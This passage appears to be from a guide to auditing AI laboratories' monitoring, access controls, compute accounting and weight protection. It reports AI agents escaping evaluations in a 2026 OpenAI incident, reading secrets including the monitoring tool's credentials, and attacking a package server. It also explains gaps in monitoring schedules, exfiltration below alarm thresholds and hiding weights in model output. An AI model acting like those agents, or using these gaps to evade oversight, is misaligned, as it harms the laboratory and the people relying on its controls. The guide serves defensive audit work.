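No sandbox test will find every way out, so a laboratory must also be able to detect an escape while it can still be stopped. Its systems must record the activity, the record must reach the monitor, the monitor must raise an alert, and someone with authority must act in time. An auditor should test each step separately, so that the laboratory knows what to repair when a test fails.

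OpenAI's July incident involved two kinds of failure that a more sensitive monitor would not have fixed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's chain-of-thought monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack. Another tool had raised an alert in June, but staff let the run continue.

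### Finding workloads that nobody monitors

The auditor first needs a list of running workloads that does not come from the monitoring system. The software that assigns jobs to machines and the cloud provider's records can each supply one. The auditor compares these lists with the sources that have sent logs in the past hour to find workloads that monitoring is missing. If a log source matches no listed workload, it may be a retired machine or a running one that the lists omit. The auditor should repeat the comparison at random times, because a short job can start and finish between two scheduled checks.

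Each workload needs to send more than one kind of log. If it sends the agent's transcript but no network logs, the monitor can examine what the agent wrote but not where its traffic went. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a common baseline that covers account permissions, network activity and the systems that administer the clusters, with extra sensors on individual machines. If a laboratory's policy requires both transcripts and network logs, and 980 of 1,000 workloads send transcripts but only 930 send both, its coverage is 93%, not 98%.

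The missing 7% could also be the riskiest. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered its highest-risk work. That monitoring did not cover the cyber evaluations, even though they ran with reduced safeguards. The auditor should therefore ask the laboratory to explain every exclusion, including deliberate ones.

A newer OpenAI system makes this reconciliation easier. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that issues an ID to every research job. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to run. An auditor can match the IDs to logs and safety cases, but this would miss any job that was never registered. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает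 ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system. The auditor should see what those searches have found and compare the list of registered jobs with an independent list of machines that run models.

Monitoring uses enough computing power to create pressure for exclusions. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power models use to produce output. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the laboratory the monitoring covers.

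### Following a record to the monitor

A machine can record an event correctly, but the record may still reach the monitoring system hours late, lose an important field on the way or disappear when traffic is heavy. To check this, the auditor writes harmless entries with unique codes at the source, looks for them in the monitoring system and measures the delay. The auditor should also compare the number of records sent and received during the busiest hours.

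In a layered monitoring system, the auditor needs to know which layer examined the record. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes such a system at OpenAI. Activation probes, which are classifiers that need little compute, check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A second model reviews what the probes flag and a random 5% of what they don't. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the events. For sensitive workloads, OpenAI also compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. Records from frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex go straight to the second model.

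The auditor can use the random 5% to estimate what the probes miss. Suppose the probes leave 100,000 stretches of activity unflagged, and the reviewer examines 5,000 of them and finds 10 serious cases. The unflagged activity then probably contains about 200 serious cases, including about 190 that the reviewer never examined. The real number could be higher, because the reviewer can miss cases too. The sample is good for measuring the probes, but it will usually miss any particular event.

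### Planting test events

To test the alerts, the auditor plants harmless events that the monitor should flag. For example, a test program could try to open a decoy password file, contact the auditor's own server or start an unregistered job. The auditor agrees the plan with a few insiders, including someone who can halt a test if it disrupts real work. The insiders hold a list of each event's planned time and code, so they can quickly tell a test from an attack. The people who answer alerts should not know the times, and the insiders should not tell them an alert is "probably the audit", because a real attack may happen during the same week.

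The events should cover nights, weekends and every type of workload, and some should involve several agents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends comparing logs across agent runs, because repeated probing or shared passwords may look suspicious only when someone views the runs together.

Suppose an auditor plants 40 events, with these results:

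| Step | Events that completed it | Events lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The system recorded the event | 38 | 2 |
| The record reached the monitor | 37 | 1 |
| The monitor raised an alert | 34 | 3 |
| Someone with authority acted within 30 minutes | 30 | 4 |

The detection rate is 34 out of 40, or 85%. End-to-end performance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and this is the figure to report, because an unanswered alert does not stop an agent. The breakdown also supports spending on response before detection, since a perfect detector would have added at most three alerts, while responders missed four events that the monitor had caught.

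The 30 minutes should start when the event happens. If they start when the alert appears, the result leaves out any delay in the monitor. "Acted" should mean that someone contained the activity, since only opening a ticket leaves the agent running.

Forty events is a small sample. Even if they were independent and typical of real events, the results would be compatible with a true end-to-end rate from about 60% to 86%. The auditor should also report how many false alerts responders receive per shift. Otherwise, a laboratory could get a perfect detection rate with a monitor that flags everything, and its staff would soon stop taking alerts seriously.

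The 75% figure is probably optimistic, because planted events tend to be easier to spot than real ones. Auditors often copy known attacks, which the monitor's developers have also studied. A harmless test may stand out because it lacks the ordinary work that would surround a real escape. Responders may also pay closer attention if they know an audit is happening.

If the test uses an AI agent, the agent may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The effect on behavior is hard to predict. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how evaluations worked were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests. A staged test can therefore produce more misbehavior than real use, and the misbehavior may be of a different kind.

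The auditor can reduce these problems by asking people outside the monitoring team to design some of the events and by basing others on recorded incidents. Real incidents discovered in some other way are an even better test, because nobody designed them to be found. If a server crash or a complaint from another company revealed an escape, the auditor can check whether the monitor had already raised an alert. There are too few of these cases to give a reliable detection rate.

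### Timing the response and rehearsing a shutdown

The auditor should record when each event happened, when the alert went out, when a person opened it, when someone decided to stop the activity and when it stopped. These times show the total delay, which can be long even if the laboratory meets each of its deadlines.

OpenAI said in August that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas on June 27 uncertain responders could let the evaluation continue.

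However, the time allowed for the alert starts only after the monitoring has detected the activity. For frontier training and internal Codex use, the reviewer checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With that schedule, an escape just after one check could wait 30 minutes for the next check, another 30 for the alert and another 30 for a decision. The agent would have been loose for an hour and a half, and OpenAI would still have met every target. An auditor should judge the targets by the longest delay they allow, though the real delay may be much shorter. In September, the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, according to Business Today.

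Responders also need permission to act. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The auditor can test such rules by asking the person on call at night to stop a designated run without contacting a manager. In another rehearsal, the first person on call should deliberately not answer. OpenAI was building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), by November work also stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. Hugging Face had to improve its response too, and according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

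Control Room is supposed to stop a job once a person or a monitor cancels the job's ID. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the ID is still authorized and refuses the request if it isn't. Raj reports that a cancellation can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system caches permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI put this critical safeguard in the inference engine rather than in the code of individual jobs because researchers constantly change that code.

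The 35 seconds cover only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running, although it can't get anything more from the model. A rehearsal should therefore record both when the model produces its last output and when any programs the agent has already started stop having an effect. The laboratory may need a separate control for those programs.

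Responders should also rehearse stopping every job of one type at once, because stopping agents one at a time would not work with as many running as in July. The rehearsal should include an outage of the shutdown service. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops model output if the system itself goes down. In November this already applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider. An auditor should confirm that the extension happened and test it on jobs that the laboratory can lose without serious harm.

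### Reading alerts that staff closed without action

The auditor should review old alerts as well as planted events, because planted events only show how people respond during an audit. The review should cover a random sample of alerts that staff closed without action, plus any that they closed within seconds or that involved a system that had already caused trouble. An experienced reviewer should judge each alert from the evidence available at the time, without seeing the original decision. Otherwise the reviewer may simply agree with the decision or, if something bad happened later, criticize it in hindsight.

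The laboratory can make these judgments more consistent by deciding in advance what counts as an incident. IANS suggests thresholds for unauthorized access, scanning, use of credentials and attempts to bypass controls, and a set response for each. The activity behind the June 27 alert would probably have crossed several of these thresholds.

The auditor should also check what changed after each alert. Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted by IANS, says OpenAI was negligent because it knew its agents were exploiting the package server but did not add enough monitoring to catch further attacks. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Whether or not that was negligent, a repeatedly attacked server should get closer monitoring, even if each alert had a harmless explanation.

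### Separating the monitor from what it monitors

Agents read secrets in OpenAI's cloud in July, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If those credentials allow changes to the tool, one break-in can disable both the protection and the monitoring that would detect its failure.

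Monitoring needs its own administrators and its own credentials, stored where the monitored systems cannot read them. An engineer who runs both a cluster and its monitoring could silence an alert about their own mistake, and an attacker who stole that engineer's account could silence alerts about the intrusion. The laboratory should also copy the logs to storage where the monitored systems can add records but cannot change or delete them. Tamper-evident logs can reveal an alteration, but investigators still need an intact copy to learn what happened.

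An auditor can test whether control of the monitoring is separate from administration of the cluster without attacking the real monitor. The auditor lists every account that can change alert rules or delete logs and checks that none of them also administers the monitored cluster. An ordinary cluster administrator then tries to delete a dummy entry from the protected copy of the logs, and the attempt should fail. The auditor also compares the copy with the original logs for several randomly chosen hours. Finally, the laboratory deliberately stops one log source to see whether anyone notices.

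Keeping the monitoring separate from engineers has drawbacks. They may take longer to diagnose a fault if they cannot change the monitoring themselves, and a central store of transcripts and network records is a valuable target for attackers. The laboratory can let engineers read the logs they need, and it should limit access to the full store as strictly as it limits access to other sensitive research.

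### What outsiders have confirmed

OpenAI has reported wider monitoring coverage since August, but its statements are hard to compare. In August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. In October, it reported full coverage of training, evaluations and tool use for models at least as capable as Astra, but coverage of only "most" workloads for models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. These statements may be compatible, because "workloads" can include jobs that the August rule did not cover. An auditor should ask for a list of the unmonitored jobs and the reason for each.

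According to the November account, monitoring now extends to all internal deployments that use tools. Staff can give an internally deployed model access to Slack, code repositories and more of the internet. OpenAI says it then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring, so a gap in monitoring coverage is more dangerous than in a closed sandbox.

OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). But Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of OpenAI's replay of the July attack. CIOL found no independent results for Control Room either, and no figures on how often OpenAI has used it or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

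The METR and Redwood pilot is the main outside evidence. It confirmed weaknesses in the monitoring but did not confirm the repairs. METR's planned second assessment could begin with the share of planted events that someone contained within 30 minutes of the event, which OpenAI has not published.

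## Checking the access of people, software and AI agents

When an alert goes out, responders need to know whose agent caused it, what that agent can reach and how to revoke its access. An access audit checks in advance whether the laboratory can answer these questions for every account.

Three kinds of identity have access to a development environment. Employees and contractors log in under their own names. Programs use service accounts, for example to make nightly backups. AI agents may act for a person, like a coding assistant fixing a bug at a researcher's request, or on their own, like an agent that restarts failed training jobs overnight.

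In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, says that an agent is neither a user nor a service account. He compares it to a brilliant intern with "no instinct for boundaries". An engineer can work out in advance which permissions a backup program needs because it does the same thing every night, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may use any permission it has.

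### Why agents strain ordinary access reviews

In an ordinary access review, managers receive a list of their team's accounts every few months and confirm which ones each person still needs. Suppose a laboratory starts 5,000 agents a day and each runs for an hour. About 208 agents are running at any moment, but 450,000 run over 90 days, so a manager checking the list once a quarter sees fewer than one in 2,000. The review therefore has to cover the template that sets the agents' permissions and the logs of how the agents used those permissions.

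Agents may also have more access than their tasks require, because the easiest way to give an agent access is to run it under the user's login. If a researcher can read 40 code repositories and start training jobs, an agent they run to fix one test can do the same. If the agent deletes a dataset, the log will record the deletion under the researcher's name. It is safer to give the agent only those permissions that the task requires and the user already has. Without the second condition, a junior researcher could use an agent to open data that they aren't allowed to see.

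There is no finished standard for these checks, so for now the laboratory and the auditor have to write their own criteria. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project on the subject in February. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reported over 600 formal responses, and the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

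### Testing accounts and permissions

The auditor begins by exporting a list of accounts from each system and comparing it with the personnel department's list of employees and the vendors' lists of contractors. An account that matches nobody on those lists may belong to a program, a former employee or an intruder. Each service account, meaning one used by a program, also needs a current employee as its owner. Otherwise, it can stay open for years after the laboratory retires the program.

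When an employee leaves, the auditor should report how long after their last working day their last credential stopped working. Closing the main login may not cancel an API key or a session that is already open. The laboratory can test this by inventing an employee, issuing the usual laptop, keys and tokens, processing a resignation and letting the auditor try every credential the next morning. The auditor should also check that the agents and scheduled jobs of real former employees were given a new owner or stopped.

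Next, the auditor looks for permissions that nobody has used for 90 days. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, security teams should frequently remove unneeded permissions. The benchmark sets no number of days, but 90 is a reasonable starting point for staff. The auditor has to check each permission separately, because someone who logs in every day may have administrator rights they last used two years ago. Some unused permissions are legitimate, such as those of an emergency account, but the owner should be able to explain them. An agent that runs for an hour should lose its permissions when its task ends.

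Privileged access is the power to change other people's permissions, read everything on a system or switch off its controls. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive assets, and permissions lapse unless someone renews them. To test this, the auditor obtains administrator access for an hour, leaves a session open and checks whether it still works after the hour ends. If the system renews the access automatically, the control fails because the access never expires.

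A second person should approve each grant of privileged access, and the auditor should check whether approvers consider the requests. If a manager approved 400 requests in a month, refused none and usually took about six seconds on each, the approvals provide very little protection. An AI agent should not count as the second person, especially if the requester controls it. In the control that Thiergart and colleagues adopt, NIST also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. In an emergency, an engineer on call at night may have to act alone. The system can allow this, alert the security team immediately and require someone else to review the engineer's actions the next day.

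The auditor then picks a random hour and lists every agent that ran during it. Each agent should have its own identity, so that the auditor can use the logs to tell its actions from those of its user and other agents. It also needs a named owner who can stop it. According to TechTarget, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, similarly advises companies to make someone responsible for responding when an AI system behaves unexpectedly.

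The auditor can judge whether an agent's permissions are narrow enough by comparing what similar agents were allowed to do with what they actually did. Suppose agents that repair test scripts can read 60 repositories, but 1,000 such agents together used only four. The laboratory should remove access to the other 56 or explain why the agents need it.

### Finding secrets and revoking them

Narrow permissions don't help much if an agent can find other people's passwords and keys, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The auditor should search for them in code repositories, container images, notebooks, logs, chat channels and agents' transcripts. The search has to include old versions of files, because a key deleted from the current version remains in the history. It should also cover laptops. The malware in the attack described below looked for the settings files of AI coding tools, according to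 *AI security red teams are neglecting release pipelines and build systems*, an article by the consulting company Okoone.

Tools that search for secrets recognize only certain formats, so the auditor should plant fake secrets and count how many the tools miss. For every real secret that still works, the laboratory should record its owner, what it gives access to and when it expires.

The auditor can then measure how quickly the laboratory revokes a stolen credential. The laboratory creates a credential that opens only dummy files, and the auditor reports it to the on-call team as stolen. The auditor keeps trying it on every system that accepts it and records the time from the report until all of them reject it.

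A theft usually involves many credentials, and failing to replace one can be disastrous. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes such a case. On May 11, malicious code from TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications, ran on the build machines of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, and leaked credentials. Grafana Labs replaced all those it believed were affected, but missed one. Sixty hours after the leak, an attacker used a bot's login to make a first malicious change, then copied all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom.

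Grafana Labs confirmed the break-in on May 16 and disabled or replaced every credential it knew to be affected within two hours. It needed almost 30 hours to do the same for every credential the attacker might have been able to reach. The second time matters more for an audit. To keep it short, a laboratory needs an up-to-date list of which machines can read which secrets, so that it doesn't have to compile one during an attack. Grafana Labs has since introduced a service that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

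### One agent's record from grant to revocation

Suppose an auditor asks a researcher to start a coding agent in the usual way and have it repair one test script. Under the laboratory's rules, each agent gets only the access its task requires and loses that access within five minutes of the task ending. The auditor reads the agent's permission record and, with the laboratory's consent, tries the agent's credential after the task.

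| Time | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The system gave the agent a new identity, named the researcher as its owner and set its access to expire at 13:00 | Pass |
| 09:00 | The agent received permission to read one code repository and propose changes to it | Pass |
| 09:00 | It also received permission to read all of the team's test results | Fail: the task required one folder |
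| 10:20 | The agent requested a dataset, and the dataset's owner approved access until 13:00 and recorded a reason | Pass |
| 11:05 | The agent started a helper agent, which used the same credential | Fail: the logs cannot separate the two |
| 11:40 | Another engineer reviewed the agent's change and accepted it | Pass |
| 12:10 | The task ended, and the system marked the credential as revoked | Unproven until someone tries the credential |
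| 12:15 | The code repository refused the credential | Pass |
| 12:15 | The store of test results still accepted it | Fail: revocation was late |
| 13:00 | Every system refused the credential | Pass: the expiry time worked |

The auditor could have found the first two failures by reading the record, but had to try the credential to find the third. The credential's expiry time limited the delay in revocation to 50 minutes. The access to all test results is probably the most urgent problem, because if it came from a template, every agent of this type has it. The auditor should check the template before examining more agents.

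### Who can change the code

Someone who can change the software that a cluster runs can affect the cluster without having an account on it. The auditor should therefore list every person, program and agent that can change the training code, the build pipeline (the automated system that turns source code into running software) or the package mirror (the laboratory's internal copy of outside software). The list should include administrators who can turn off the review requirement.

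RAND's SL3 benchmark requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the rule. To test this, the auditor uses an ordinary engineer's account and tries to submit a harmless change without a review, approve a change made from that same account, and alter a change after someone else has approved it. All three attempts should fail. The auditor also compares the code in some running training jobs with the version reviewers approved. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to fool AI reviewers, so a person should approve changes to sensitive code even if an AI has already checked them.

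The TanStack attack shows how malicious code can pass through a trusted build pipeline. According to GitLab's security advisory, the attacker combined three known weaknesses:

1. A misconfigured pipeline ran code that an outsider had submitted.
2. That code planted files in a cache shared with the project's own builds.
3. During a later build, malicious code took a publishing token from the build machine's memory.

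The attacker then published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports.

The packages carried valid signed records of where they came from. According to the website devtake, this was the first documented case of a malicious package on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, with valid provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for securing software builds. The records were accurate, because TanStack's own pipeline had built the packages. Such a signature can show which pipeline produced a package and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the code was safe when it went in. Laboratories should still check signatures, because without that check an attacker wouldn't need to break into the pipeline.

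OpenAI was among the victims. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. The repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced them and asked Mac users to update. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had used the credentials or reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

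After an earlier incident, OpenAI had begun configuring its package managers to refuse very new packages. This would have stopped the download, but the two devices did not have the new settings yet. An auditor who read the policy would have found a well-designed control. To find out where it worked, the auditor could publish a harmless new package and try to install it on randomly chosen laptops, build machines and sandboxes.

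A short waiting period would probably have been enough to avoid the malicious TanStack versions, because an outside researcher reported them about 20 minutes after they appeared. A long waiting period can delay urgent security fixes. For example, RAND's SL3 benchmark requires critical security updates to be installed on staff devices within two days, which a seven-day wait would make impossible. The laboratory therefore needs a way to review and approve security fixes before the waiting period ends.

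TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders because it was not monitoring its own releases. A laboratory can check for the same gap by adding an unexpected but harmless package to its internal mirror and seeing whether anyone notices.

### Insiders and the cost of tight permissions

Experts disagree about how often laboratories should rescreen staff for trustworthiness. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for extensive screening every six months for employees with access to weights or other sensitive systems. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues divides jobs into five sensitivity levels and rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A laboratory could follow this draft and still miss RAND's benchmark for SL3, a lower security level. The auditor should check whether the laboratory kept to the interval it promised, and needs to see only the dates and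 outcomes of the screenings, not employees' personal files.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state. An honest employee may also help an attacker unknowingly. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to share the employee's ideals. This is a strong argument for two-person rules, which work even when nobody knows which employee is dishonest. RAND also wants outside testers to receive an employee's credentials so that the laboratory can see how much damage one insider could do.

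Colleagues sometimes notice a problem first. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. But the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues use lists disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers as possible warning signs, and a researcher who keeps complaining about poor security might show both. An auditor should check whether staff who raised concerns were more likely to be monitored more closely, because that may discourage others from speaking up.

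Gomez and colleagues expect audits of access controls and similar systems to cause only moderate friction, because these systems are usually outside the main path to a model's release. Tight permissions can take up much more of researchers' time than the audits do. If 300 researchers each made two access requests a week and lost half an hour waiting for each, the laboratory would lose 300 hours a week, roughly the working time of seven or eight people.

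Researchers can also object that they often don't know which data or tools they'll need until an experiment gives an unexpected result. Access is especially hard to restrict for some work, such as debugging models and studying how they work. RAND acknowledges that popular software for these tasks needs full access to the weights, which its SL3 benchmark allows only on an isolated network. RAND's experts disagreed most about high-security measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration or culture.

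Security teams can reply that researchers need fewer permissions if the laboratory gives them better tools. RAND thinks restricted interfaces to the weights can significantly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Thiergart and colleagues similarly let AI models run experiments without full human review, but only in confined environments outside the weight enclaves.

The researchers' objection is convincing for everyday experiments, where the laboratory can approve common requests in advance. It is much weaker for copying weights, changing other people's permissions or turning off monitoring, because few researchers need to do these things and a single mistake can do serious damage. The auditor should measure how long requests take and look for shared passwords and borrowed accounts, which often mean the official process is too slow.

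## Checking compute and model weights

Someone with valid permissions can still use a month of computing on an unapproved model or copy the weights a little at a time. An access review can easily miss both, so the auditor has to measure how the laboratory used its chips and how much data left its weight storage.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting checks whether declared work accounts for nearly all the computing that a laboratory's chips could have done. If it does, too little remains for a large undeclared run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out the method for treaties, where a government might be trying to cheat. In a laboratory, a discrepancy is more likely to come from a side project, a stolen account, an agent that has started its own jobs or bad record-keeping. Fairly simple checks can find many of these, but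 they would not stop a company determined to deceive its auditor.

The auditor first counts the chips from purchase records and cloud contracts, and checks serial numbers in a few randomly chosen racks. Multiplying chips by hours gives the most compute the laboratory could have used. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, records where each job ran and for how long. The auditor matches every job to a declared training run, evaluation or other approved use, then subtracts the hours when chips were idle or broken from that maximum.

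Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and the audit covers 30 days:

| Item | Chip-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 72.0 million | Chip inventory × 720 hours |
| Logged to declared work | 69.5 million | Scheduler |
| Idle or failed | 1.8 million | Hardware monitoring and repair records |
| Unexplained | 0.7 million | What remains |

The gap is only about 1%, but it can hide a substantial training run. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 0.7 million chip-hours come to about 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten months with gaps of this size could hide a training run at that threshold.

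The auditor should also check how the missing hours are distributed. Restarts and maintenance might explain seven missing hours on every chip, but if the same total is concentrated on fewer chips, it is equivalent to about 970 chips running all month, which looks much more like a training run. The laboratory should decide in advance how large a gap it will accept, based on the smallest run it wants to rule out. Ruling out a run of 10²³ operations requires a gap below 0.1%.

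### Hours logged to the wrong job

A user can hide more computing in the 69.5 million logged hours than in the gap, by giving a job a misleading name. The auditor can check for this by estimating how much computing a declared run should have needed. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 7.2 trillion training tokens would need 4.32 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. If the scheduler lists 40 million chip-hours under that run, the laboratory has to explain the extra 10 million, which is about 14 times the gap in the table.

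The difference may have an innocent explanation, since chips running at 30% of their peak speed instead of 40% would account for all of it. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, and that training runs commonly achieve about 50%. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the model requires. The auditor should ask for the utilization that engineers measured during the run, because someone could choose a later estimate to make the numbers fit.

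*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a check that needs no access to code or weights. Once a second, it collects nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power draw and memory use. If a job is labelled as only running a finished model, its readings should not resemble those of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a result in which such readings identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when someone had disguised them. The method is therefore useful for finding mislabelled jobs, but normal readings do not prove that a suspicious job is labelled correctly.

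A laboratory can also prevent some chips from joining a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a finished model, but could not exchange data quickly enough to contribute to a large run. The auditor could then test the network limit instead of examining every job. The limit might slow legitimate work with images or video, so it suits some clusters better than others.

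### Cross-checks with bills and power meters

For rented chips, the cloud bill is the easiest check on the scheduler's records because providers usually charge by the chip-hour. If the provider billed five million chip-hours and the scheduler recorded 4.6 million, the laboratory either paid for 400,000 chip-hours it did not use or ran something outside the scheduler.

An electricity bill is harder to interpret. Suppose a busy chip draws 700 watts and an idle one draws 100. If the chips were really busy for all 1.8 million hours in the "idle or failed" row, they would have used an extra 1,080 megawatt-hours, only about 2% of their total. The weather could change the electricity used for cooling by a similar amount. Meters on individual racks would be more useful, because the auditor could see immediately if a rack drew full power while the scheduler listed its chips as idle.

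A power meter might also detect training by its rhythm, since power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They had no measurements from a real facility, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations.

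Measuring how much computing took place from power use is even harder, because the energy needed for one operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a power meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 5.9% of capacity, even when auditors can repeat the declared work under favorable conditions. Auditors can use a meter to expose a false scheduler record, but not to explain a 1% gap.

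### Listing every copy of the weights

Some dangerous jobs are too small for compute accounting to catch. For example, further training that removes a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of 10²⁴ operations. But this training requires reading the weights, so the auditor should account for the weights as well as the chips.

An inventory might begin like this invented one:

| Copy | Who can read it | Where decryption happens | How it could leave |
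|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | 12 engineers and the training software | Memory of the training cluster | Storage network, job logs |
| Backup | Nobody, unless two key holders approve | On the machine that restores it | Stolen disks plus keys, or a restore to the wrong machine |
| Public model | The serving software | Memory of the inference servers | Model responses, administrator tools |
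| Compressed research copy | 60 researchers | Research cluster | Notebooks, file shares, sandboxes |
| Copy at a cloud partner | The partner's software and administrators | The partner's data center | The partner's network |

The auditor should check the compressed research copy first because it is the smallest, more people can read it than any other copy, and researchers may not think of it as "the weights" since it performs slightly worse. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require full read access. The auditor should ask why each of the 60 researchers needs the file itself, when many could work through an interface that returns only results.

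To find copies missing from the inventory, the auditor can search storage for very large files and for known fragments of the weights. A fragment search will miss compressed copies because compression changes the data, so the auditor also needs the records of who read the originals. The auditor should be able to account for all the data read, just as for chip-hours. If a laboratory loaded a two-terabyte model directly from storage 50 times in a week, storage should have sent out about 100 terabytes. If it sent 102, someone may have made an extra copy.

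This count does not detect a thief who copies the weights from a server's memory after a legitimate load. The auditor should check who can read that memory and match every release of a decryption key to a planned load. A thief can do little with an encrypted backup without the key, so a key sent to an unlisted machine is at least as serious as a missing disk.

### Testing the rate limit and its exceptions

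The two-terabyte model from the SL5 weight enclave example could hold one trillion parameters at two bytes each. Storing each parameter in four bits reduces this to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality. On a fast connection, either copy can leave in minutes instead of days:

| Copy | Time to send at 10 gigabits a second | Time to send at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
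| Four bits per parameter | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |

The auditor can test the ordinary limit of 10 megabits a second with a dummy file, as in the enclave. But a laboratory also needs exceptions. For example, moving a model to a new data center at that speed would take weeks, so engineers will open a faster route. If they leave it open half an hour too long, someone could send out the entire model.

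An exception should therefore limit the amount of data as well as the time. An hour at 10 gigabits a second is enough to send out 4.5 terabytes, more than twice the size of the full model. To test this, the auditor asks for permission to send a 100-gigabyte dummy file to one approved address, which should take 80 seconds. The auditor then tries to send it to a different address, send a larger file, and send another file after the first has arrived. All three attempts should fail. The auditor should also compare the amount of data sent under each past exception with the amount approved.

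A patient thief may stay below both the limit and the alarm. If the security team receives an alert when more than 50 gigabytes leave in a day, a thief who sends 40 gigabytes a day can remove the compressed copy in 12 and a half days. The alarm should also use running totals over several months and combine destinations that belong to the same person. The auditor can test it by sending out slightly less random data each day than the daily threshold.

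Servers that run a public model need a separate limit on outgoing data because they send so much text. If they produce a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, legitimate responses take up about 32 megabits a second, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would shut down the product. An attacker who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in those responses, so the auditor should test whether the laboratory would notice responses that the model did not generate.

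### Confidential computing and attestation

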